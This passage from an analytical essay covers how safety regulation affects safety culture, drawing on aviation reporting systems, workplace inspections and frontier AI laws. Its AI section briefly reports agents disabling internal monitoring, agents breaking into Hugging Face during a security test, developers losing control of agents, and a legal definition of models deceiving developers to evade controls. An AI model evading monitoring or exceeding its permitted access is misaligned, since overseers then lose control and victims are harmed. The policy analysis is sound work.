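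Audits also give a mixed picture. *State of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories*, a survey of laboratories that study prion diseases, found that those at higher biosafety levels did not consistently follow procedures better. *Analysis of compliance issues and influencing factors*, an audit in Lishui, China, found that only 66% of institutions met the standard for documenting their safety systems and 52% met the standard for labelling, while 89% of individual laboratories used their safety cabinets properly. These laboratories neglected paperwork more than safe practice, which is the opposite of paper compliance.

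On this evidence, over-strict rules probably irritate people in laboratories but are not the main reason they take risks there. Habituation and career pressure explain the reported lapses at least as well, and both would remain if every rule made sense. Frontier developers could also make the mistake of getting used to risk, since a company that has released many models without a disaster has learned little about how likely a rare one is.

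### Safety clutter

In 2018, the workplace researchers Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues used the term "safety clutter" for red tape that people create in the name of safety. They said it can build up when several activities do the same job, when a rule for dangerous work spreads to people who do safe work, or when a simple precaution grows into a detailed procedure. Safety tasks are also easier to add than to remove, because accidents regularly prompt new ones and firms rarely have an occasion to review old ones. Rae and his colleagues argued that clutter uses up time, makes people cynical and leads to "surface compliance".

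For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from the Australian construction industry, including contractors, regulators and union officials. One union official said that local law requires a written "safe work method statement" only for high-risk work, but that firms had extended these statements to parking the car and walking to the front gate. The official also complained of statements 32 pages long. According to an employers' representative, firms knew that nobody read such documents, so they gave workers an extra card to fill in before each task, which covered much of the same material.

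Some interviewees thought clutter made work more dangerous. One contractor spent perhaps 70% of some weeks on administration and 30% on site. Another said workers take shortcuts because a form might take two days to come back for a job that takes half an hour. This comes close to the harm Arnold feared, because the workers skip whatever useful check the form was meant to trigger. But it doesn't show that they become careless about other precautions. The researchers also asked people specifically about clutter, and construction firms helped fund the study.

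It is often hard to tell clutter from a useful precaution. For *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues ran three focus groups with experienced safety practitioners and observed work on 11 building sites. They sorted clutter into four families, three of which covered activities that were useful in principle but badly designed, delivered or used. They concluded that there isn't yet enough evidence to say that clutter causes serious injuries. Lim and colleagues add that no one has tested what happens when firms remove the supposed clutter. This is a serious gap because habituation will make a precaution against a rare danger look like clutter to an experienced worker who has never needed it.

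### How much of it firms create themselves

*How deregulation can become overregulation* (Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 35 people at Norwegian salmon-farming companies and 10 officers on coastal cargo ships. Both industries are under management-based regulation, and the rules are fairly simple. Companies must have a safety management system that suits their work, and the authorities check that they do. But the interviewees said that procedures had multiplied rapidly and that few people read them.

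One ship's officer recalled throwing away a set of simple sheets and receiving 23 binders instead. Shipping companies often buy a ready-made system from a consultant, sometimes one written for a large offshore vessel, and the crew carry on working as before. An auditor criticised one crew for not planning each voyage, although their voyages were all the same. Companies commonly respond to such complaints by adding a procedure, which is easy and will satisfy the auditor next time. On the fish farms, a manager in charge of safety procedures did not expect staff to read them. Another manager said "one gets hung" if something goes wrong in a task without a written procedure.

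The researchers attribute the growth to the need to make practical work easy to audit, managers' fear of blame, and companies' efforts to give auditors what they expect. Government was only one source of pressure. On the fish farms, insurers and private certification bodies required more than the law did and audited more often.

The law allowed better systems than these. One fish-farming company had a simple one that its employees liked. A ship's officer thought that the international safety code helped, and that colleagues who disliked it often didn't know how much they could adapt it. Størkersen and colleagues analysed only what people said about excessive rules, so their article makes the systems look worse than the full interviews would. But the law was partly responsible for these binders, since many companies bought them to pass an audit that it required.

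Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, co-wrote both the Norwegian study and the 2018 paper on clutter. His earlier paper *The bureaucratization of safety* (2014) examined how safety has increasingly become a bureaucratic activity that organisations measure. His *Safety after neoliberalism* connects bureaucratic overreach to privatisation and deregulation, because when government stops specifying what to do, firms have to prove to everyone else that they are doing enough.

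An Australian estimate suggests that the rules private firms impose on themselves are expensive. The consultancy Deloitte put their annual cost at A$155 billion, compared with A$94 billion for government rules, according to a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2014). The business news site SmartCompany reported that Deloitte surveyed only 137 businesses, and the figures cover all kinds of rules, including useful ones.

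Rules from inside an organisation may also do more harm than rules from outside it. *Red Tape, Organizational Performance, and Employee Outcomes* (George, Pandey and colleagues, 2021) pooled earlier research in public administration and found that red tape had a small-to-medium negative effect on both performance and employees. The effect was significantly smaller when the red tape came from outside. This fits the experiments in which people minded a minimum less when their own partner had not chosen it. But if a company turns a law into an internal procedure, its engineers may not know where the rule came from and may blame the company.

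Another meta-analysis from the same year, *Pathology or Inconvenience?* (Blom, Borst and Voorn, 2021), also found that red tape alienates people, but the effect on performance seemed negligible. If so, staff can resent a rule without doing their jobs noticeably worse, and resentment need not lead to harm. Neither analysis settles the question for safety. Blom and colleagues point out that few studies followed people over time and that many relied on single respondents, so employees who were already unhappy may have reported more red tape.

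### Firms that comply on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of how a whole firm can comply for show. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but barely specified what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, Edelman argued that these structures were partly symbolic, because they showed that the employer was paying attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired and promoted.

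Her later work explains how symbols can replace the law's purpose. When a law is ambiguous, personnel managers and lawyers interpret it by writing policies that should protect the firm in court, and other firms copy them. Eventually judges start to treat the policies as evidence that a firm obeys the law, without looking closely at whether they work. Edelman and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such policies, so that firms were helping to decide what the law required of them.

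Symbolic structures sometimes have real effects. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but employers saw broader gains when they made specific people responsible for progress through dedicated staff, committees and plans. Training also worked better at those employers. A safety office that is accountable for results may therefore achieve something even if the company created it for appearances.

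In *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite reported a similar problem in nursing homes. They called it ritualism, meaning that people accept the procedures for reaching a goal but lose sight of the goal. For example, a home might write a careful plan for each resident because inspectors ask to see one, while the nurses never look at it. The staff need not be cynical, and may sincerely believe that good care consists of keeping good records.

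Their comparison of countries found that Australian inspectors' ratings were more reliable than American ones, even though the Australian standards were vaguer. American inspectors worked with more than 500 federal standards, while Australian inspectors in the late 1980s had 31 broad ones, such as a requirement for a homelike environment. No inspector could properly check 500 standards, so different inspectors concentrated on different ones. With 31, they could talk to residents and staff and discuss each standard in turn.

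Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan also viewed broad duties favourably in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom before the European Union's current data protection law took effect. American and German privacy law differed greatly, but leading firms in both countries had senior privacy officers who influenced strategy and product design. In France and Spain, privacy officers tended to have less influence and put more of their effort into formal requirements, such as registering databases with the authorities.

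Bamberger and Mulligan credit open-ended duties combined with active regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice, so a firm couldn't protect itself by completing a fixed list of tasks. It needed someone who could anticipate what the regulator and the public would object to next. Laws that forced firms to disclose data breaches made misjudging those objections more damaging. German firms had a different reason to take privacy seriously, since the law required many of them to appoint a data protection officer whose independence was protected.

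Ari Ezra Waldman disagrees. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and other technology workers as well as privacy officers, and found that the officers' ambitions often didn't reach the people who designed products. Many engineers thought privacy meant only security or giving users notice. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he used Edelman's theory to argue that companies were treating policies, assessments and training records as if they were privacy protection. Vendors had begun selling software to produce the necessary records.

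Facebook's case gives his argument some support. The company's 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, even though Facebook learned during this period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. The public heard the full story only in 2018, and the commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement.

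The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan concentrated on privacy officers at firms with strong reputations, who had reason to describe their own work as influential. Waldman interviewed people further down the hierarchy, but he did not compare countries, so his interviews can't show that a different kind of law would have done better. Privacy officers may well have gained influence under broad duties while many engineers hardly noticed. None of the researchers measured how well firms protected people's data. Anyone studying an AI company should talk to the engineers who run the tests as well as the head of safety.

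### Which rules lead to paper compliance

What the inspector looks at seems to matter more than whether a rule is broad or detailed. Paper compliance is easiest when the inspector sees only documents. One fish-farming manager said that some auditors would walk past a crane in terrible condition whose approval had expired, because they cared about other things. Staff learned what each auditor liked and prepared for it, which one ship's captain compared to telling parents what they want to hear. Inspectors who look at the work can do better. As outsiders, they can also notice problems that staff have grown used to. A ship's officer said that an internal auditor noticed everything that he and a colleague "had become blind to".

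Legal requirements get people to fill in forms. In the survey reported by Scientific American, almost two-thirds of British scientists used their organisation's approved form for assessing risks, which Britain's safety regulator requires, compared with a quarter of Americans. More than half of the American scientists assessed risks informally. These figures can't show which country's experiments were safer.

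Firms also produce more paperwork when they expect punishment for a missing document but not for a useless one. A regulator told Lim and colleagues that firms keep old procedures because they fear being held to account if they change them and an accident follows. Having several overseers makes this worse. One contractor had nine audits in 20 days, and another kept rewriting its safety system because four or five outside auditors each wanted something different. Frontier developers that answer to several governments could face the same problem.

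Who writes the procedures also matters. Crews ignored manuals that consultants had written for other ships, and Waldman found privacy work going to vendors and lawyers. People who didn't help write a plan are less likely to know which parts are important, and can more easily treat it all as somebody else's paperwork.

Broad duties are risky if the regulator is passive. In Edelman's account, weak enforcement let employers decide what compliance meant. American privacy officers, by contrast, gained influence partly because they couldn't predict what the Federal Trade Commission would do. If a regulator only checks whether a plan exists, firms have an incentive to buy one just to pass the check. Detailed rules can avoid this problem when they concern something visible, such as a guard on a machine, but they also lead to paper compliance when they concern records or when there are too many rules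 to check.

These conclusions come mostly from interviews and comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much each feature contributes. They do suggest a practical test for AI rules, which is whether inspectors check more than documents. An inspector who reruns some of a company's safety tests, or asks its engineers what they did about a worrying result, is much more likely to find out whether the company's safety framework affects the work than one who only reads the framework.

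## Fear of punishment and the reporting of mistakes

An inspector who asks engineers about a worrying test result learns something only if they are willing to talk. Often only the person who made a mistake knows about it. If reporting it could lead to her losing her licence or her employer being sued, she has a good reason to keep quiet, and the company's lawyers may prefer that she not write it down. This could happen even if staff agreed with every rule, so it is a different worry from Arnold's. The aviation industry has been working on this problem for about fifty years.

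### How fear reduces reporting

One component of safety culture, according to the psychologist James Reason, is a "reporting culture", in which people are prepared to report their errors and near misses. GAIN, an international network of airlines, regulators and unions, built on his work in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The guide argues that a safety information system depends on the willing participation of the workers who deal directly with the hazard.

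Two European episodes show what can happen when those workers lose trust. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off from Amsterdam in poor visibility because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon, incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by 50%.

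In *Learning from Incidents*, Henning Christensen (2007), who was a director at Denmark's aviation regulator, describes what happened when incident reports became public. In 1997, the country's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal their contents. Airlines complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the regulator additional information. In 1998, the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

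Neither episode had a comparison group, and other things may have changed in those years. But the falls were large and the triggers fairly mild, since the Dutch controllers were not punished and the Danish regulator only lost its ability to keep information confidential. A few visible cases may be enough to discourage everyone else from reporting mistakes.

Dekker and Laursen write that people hold back reports because they expect retribution from their immediate superiors or others in the organisation, not only because they fear regulators and prosecutors. Removing the regulator would leave the fear of retribution within the organisation in place.

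### Confidential reporting in the United States

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

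The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to somebody other than the agency that could take away their licences, so it asked NASA to run the system. This began in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system protects people who report:

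1. A pilot or mechanic sends NASA a description of what happened, with her name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to her as proof that she reported. It keeps no copy, unless the report describes a crime or an accident.
3. NASA removes other details that could identify her or anyone else involved.
4. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone, again with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

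If the FAA learns about the violation from another source, such as radar, it can still formally find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if she reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, she had not broken the rules in the previous five years, and the event does not reveal that she is unfit to do the job. This gives people a selfish reason to report quickly, before they know whether anyone else noticed.

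Reporting is voluntary, yet NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The agency generally receives over 10,000 a month and has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. These figures show that people trust the system, but they are a poor measure of danger. SKYbrary's article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on how often a problem appears in the reports.

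### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark went further and made reporting compulsory. In 2000, the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why controllers did not report their mistakes. A parliamentary committee asked for more detail, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law.

According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for it. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report an incident or revealing who reported one is punishable by a fine. The law also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, which caused the trouble in 1997.

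The incentive to report is stronger because pilots and controllers both have to do it. If a controller lets two aircraft get too close, one of the pilots will probably report it. The controller keeps her immunity only if she reports it too, so staying silent is riskier than reporting.

Denmark's air traffic service, Naviair, backed up these promises. Supervisors put the reports in a locked compartment that only safety investigators could open. The investigators also briefed controllers and shared their conclusions with each person who had filed a report. They could still recommend retraining for someone whose skills had slipped, but not as a punishment.

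Reporting increased sharply, as the table shows. The table combines figures from GAIN's guide and Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

| What people reported | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents reported by controllers | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
| Aircraft getting too close, reported by controllers | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
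| Flight incidents, mostly from pilots | Baseline | More than 75% higher over two years |

Reports of serious events roughly tripled, which is probably a more useful figure than the overall rise from 15 to 980. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have been about aircraft getting too close, while many of the 980 concerned small deviations or technical faults that nobody had reported before. Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year, so controllers had presumably been hiding most of the serious events.

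It is also hard to say how much of the increase came from immunity, because the same law introduced compulsory reporting, confidentiality and fines for failing to report, and Naviair added an investigation department at about the same time. Immunity might have achieved little without these other changes. The fall in reports after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because the main thing that changed then was who could read the reports. Part of the increase after the law may have been a recovery from that fall. If flight reports had halved and stayed at that level until 2001, a rise of 75% would still have left them below their 1996 level.

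The increase in reports lasted, with the Danish regulator receiving about 3,700 a year until early 2007. It is less certain that flying became safer. Early reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft nearly entered a runway without permission, and the regulator ran a campaign against this in 2002. Reported cases among private pilots rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then dropped to 9 by 2006. The drop may show that the campaign worked, but the counts also depend on people's willingness to report.

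### Just culture and its limit

Reason calls the principle behind these systems "just culture". He defines it as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to provide safety information, or even rewarded for it, but are also clear about the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He thought a "no-blame" culture, by contrast, failed to confront people who knowingly and repeatedly took dangerous risks.

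Organisations with a just culture usually distinguish negligence from recklessness, also called gross negligence. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that she should have noticed, while a reckless person sees an obvious risk and takes it without a good reason. The organisation might retrain the negligent person but can punish the reckless one. In doubtful cases, investigators can ask whether another competent, well-motivated person might have made the same error in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. Reason wrote that in aviation organisations that had tried this approach, only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events seemed to deserve blame.

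GAIN's guide also presents the opposing view, from the American Law Institute's model criminal code, that the threat of punishment for carelessness gives people an extra motive to think before they act. Two legal scholars, Paul Robinson and Jane Grall, reply that the threat can't deter a negligent person because she is unaware of the risk. This reply is too strong, since people who fear punishment may pay more attention and notice risks they would have missed. But the extra attention has to be worth more than the reports people don't file because they fear punishment, and in aviation such reports seem to have been very valuable.

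A regulator's promise to be lenient may not be enough to get people to report their mistakes. New Zealand's aviation authority has tried to act only against recklessness, although the law also lets it act against carelessness. The authority believes that the law's wording is why many people in aviation still hesitate to report, and that parliament needs to change it. Denmark and the United States instead put protection for people who report into binding rules.

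Danish aviation complicates the idea that regulation weakens safety culture. Legal penalties and disclosure rules made workers afraid to report mistakes, and then a new law made them much more willing. The law made reporting compulsory and added a fine for failing to report, but it worked because it also removed most of the risk of reporting.

### What the state AI laws protect

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first American state law to require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

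- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

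Developers must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. The office or the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. The law resembles Denmark's in this respect.

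But SB 53 gives companies no immunity for what they report. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can receive the reports and is not barred from using them as evidence. A large developer also risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks its own safety framework, so an engineer who writes that her team skipped a test the framework requires may be documenting a violation. The law comes closest to a just culture in its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

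If a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance the authorities will discover an incident it doesn't report, its expected penalty for staying silent is at most $200,000. Silence is cheaper if reporting would add more than that to its expected lawsuit costs, though the company may report anyway out of principle or concern for its reputation.

Whistleblowers make silence riskier, much as the second pilot does in Denmark. SB 53 bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share disclosures with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her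 dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

However, the definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who finds a problem in someone else's project would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on the state's general labour law. Illinois's SB 315 covers both incidents and whistleblowers.

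Denmark's immunity would be hard to copy in AI. Danish law protects individual pilots and controllers, whose slips are mostly accidental. A company that releases a poorly tested model has usually done so deliberately, and it should not be able to avoid responsibility by reporting itself within 72 hours. It would make more sense to prevent an engineer's report from being used against her, or to send the reports to a body that can't sue, as the FAA did with NASA.

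### Incidents that companies find themselves

The reporting deadline in SB 53 runs from when the company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI systems. Companies and other operators detected only 24 (5%) through their own monitoring. The other 456 became known through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits.

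AI companies may find more than one in twenty of their own mistakes, because the database collects incidents that became public, and a company that catches a problem early may never tell anyone about it. The incidents also come from many sectors, including health care and policing, so they are not a sample of what happens at frontier developers.

The study also reports that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed full or partial compliance with the European Union's requirement to monitor AI systems after release, compared with 5.3% of the others. The first figure is based on only 24 cases, so each one shifts it by about four percentage points. Mumtaz and her colleagues warn that organisations that monitor their systems may simply be better run. More fundamentally, their software used the way an incident came to light as one of its signs of compliance, so internally detected incidents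 were bound to score well. The study supports the modest claim that people outside the companies brought most publicly known AI failures to light. It can't show whether this is because companies didn't look for the failures, didn't notice them or didn't disclose them.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits in 2026

American authorities began to demand AI companies' safety records in 2026. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened a consumer protection inquiry that summer and asked the two companies for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later in October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices gave American privacy officers their influence, so it could strengthen safety teams too. But a company that expects investigators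 to read its incident reports also has a reason to write them cautiously.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is suing under its public nuisance law and its law against unfair business practices. It is asking for court orders and a penalty of $2,500 per violation. SB 53 may not have required a report of the break-in, since nobody died or was injured and the agents were taking part in a security test.

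California's suit against OpenAI shows how a company's records can be used against it. The state claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and an engineer's written warning could support such a claim. Florida had already used internal warnings in a similar way in June, when it accused OpenAI of ignoring and suppressing them (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). California also cites OpenAI's publications, including one disclosing that AI agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

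But California also objects to secrecy. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The state also claims that the company answered its subpoena with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent, has published its own technical report and an independent one, and is being singled out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

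A company could respond to this pressure by publishing more, which would close the gap between 80 and 27. It could also investigate less, or ask staff to discuss problems only by phone. The suit punishes concealment from the public, but problems that nobody wrote down are hard to detect.

There is good evidence that legal exposure can change what people at a technology company write down. In *How Google Spent 15 Years Creating a Culture of Concealment* (2024), The New York Times reported that Google's executives sent a memo in 2008, while the company faced competition inquiries, telling employees to think twice before writing to one another about sensitive topics. The company also set its internal chat tool to delete messages by default. A federal judge wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by Google's efforts to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". These cases concerned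 competition law, where a careless phrase hurts a company in court more than it helps employees do their work. Safety records are more useful to a company, so it would lose more by discouraging them.

There seems to be no comparable evidence yet about safety records at frontier developers. The public record shows only what OpenAI published, and OpenAI kept publishing after the investigation began. California served its subpoena on 30 September 2026. Early in October OpenAI disclosed the disabled monitoring, and about a month later it released research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This counts against a strong chilling effect, but lawyers can review publications before release, and engineers' private notes might change before publications do. A fair test would compare internal incident reports from before and after the subpoenas, but at present only the companies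 and their investigators could do that.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The clearest complaint about candour at an AI company arose from a dispute between OpenAI and its staff. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

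The three researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

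The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that works with outside evaluators needs rules about confidential information, and people can break those rules with good intentions. But colleagues who can't tell what was prohibited may become more careful about what they say, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. Just culture requires people to know in advance what will get them punished, and the two sides still disagree about what the dismissals were for.

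No regulator took part in the dispute, so a company can put candour at risk without any outside rule requiring it to. But the federal and Californian investigations were already under way and may have made OpenAI more protective of its information. SB 53 might not have helped the researchers, because its special protection covers disclosures to government authorities and certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to METR.

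## What inspections and fines do to safety

Economists have studied workplace inspections in the United States, where safety agencies have chosen some workplaces at random, and found that injuries fall on average after an inspection. Inspectors arrive without warning, order changes and impose fines, often on people who think they know the job better. If the resentment this causes usually outweighed the benefit, injuries would rise.

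### Random inspections in California

Inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint. These workplaces have more injuries to begin with, so comparing them with uninspected workplaces makes inspections look harmful. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, so comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection makes inspections look helpful even if they have no effect.

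Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided both problems. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. The researchers studied 409 of these workplaces, all single-site firms with at least ten employees. They matched each one with a similar-sized firm in the same industry and region that was eligible for an inspection but not chosen.

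The table combines the paper's results with those in Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress, which has the same title. The paper's intervals for injuries and costs seem to be in logarithms, so the table shows them converted to percentages.

| Outcome | Effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | 9.4% lower | 2% to 16% lower |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8% to 40% lower |
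| Employment | 2.7% higher | 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher |
| Payroll | 0.5% higher | 2% lower to 3% higher |
| Sales | 0.2% higher | 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher |

Inspected firms were also no more likely to go out of business. By 2006, 4.4% had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with a moderate loss of sales, but they make a large loss of jobs unlikely.

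Under-reporting could have distorted the results. Employers must log injuries, and inspectors often find the log incomplete and demand a better one, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, the reported injury rate at very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The researchers therefore counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. According to Levine, an inspection doesn't change anyone's incentives to record those claims.

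Frightened employees might still file fewer claims after an inspection. But they would most likely leave out minor injuries, which would raise the average cost of the remaining claims. Instead, the average cost fell by about 18%, because total costs fell by more than the number of injuries. This is only a rough check, since the intervals around these estimates are wide.

The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. The US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence "moderate" rather than high. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had to find the comparison firms themselves because they didn't know all the firms on the list the agency drew from.

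Levine also reasoned that if most of Cal/OSHA's rules were expensive and useless, enforcing them should have raised costs without preventing injuries, but the opposite happened. This is evidence against the idea that most safety rules are senseless, but it concerns only the average rule. Some may have been as pointless as Arnold's fifteen-minute handwash, with better ones making up for them.

### Larger studies of federal inspections

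The same three researchers later studied the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which used a lottery to select some of its targets from workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over that year and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and for those the estimated reduction is 4%, or 0.8 fewer injuries each. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

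The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. Within the next three years, OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen for inspection. The smaller estimate did not adjust for this, which probably explains part of the difference. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even by the smaller estimate, the agency spent only about $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

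In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces with injury rates just above and just below a cutoff above which OSHA inspected much more often. They estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 cases per 100 full-time workers in which someone missed work, changed jobs or had to do lighter duties. In the 2019 version of the study, the effect was clearest in manufacturing and weaker in health services.

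The size of the benefit is uncertain, but none of these studies found that inspections made the average workplace more dangerous. Backlash may still have reduced the benefit, and some workplaces may have become less safe.

### Fines and attention

Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, studied single-site manufacturers in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections that led to a fine reduced injuries by an average of 19–24% a year for the next two years, while inspections without a fine had no such effect. The researchers also found no effect at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

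The fine itself may not explain the difference between inspections with and without a penalty. OSHA did not choose at random whom to fine, because inspectors impose fines where they find violations. Many of the inspections without a penalty therefore probably left the employer with little to fix.

An earlier paper by the same team, *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010), is more relevant to safety culture. It found that inspections with penalties also affected types of injury that OSHA's standards don't cover. The researchers concluded that some inspections lead managers to take precautions beyond what the rules require. Enforcing some precautions seems to have encouraged others, whereas Arnold feared that resentment of a bad rule would spread to useful precautions. In the earlier sum, voluntary effort (*c*) probably rose, which would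 make enforcement and culture complements.

Mendeloff and Gray (2005) offer an explanation they call a behavioural model. In the usual economic model, a firm already spends what suits it best on safety, and an inspection only changes the costs and benefits. In the behavioural model, managers attend to one problem at a time, and an inspection draws their attention to safety. A fine could then work as a reminder even if it is too small to matter financially.

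OSHA's small fines don't backfire as the day-care fine for late pickup in Haifa did, perhaps because an employer that pays still has to fix the hazard, and penalties for a repeat violation are about ten times as high. Parents in Haifa could pay and keep arriving late.

### Publicity

Employers can also learn from other employers' penalties. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with penalties of at least $40,000 (or $45,000 in some regions). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares what happened around workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff and around those with penalties just below it. The two groups' violations were probably about equally bad, but only the workplaces above the cutoff were likely to get a press release.

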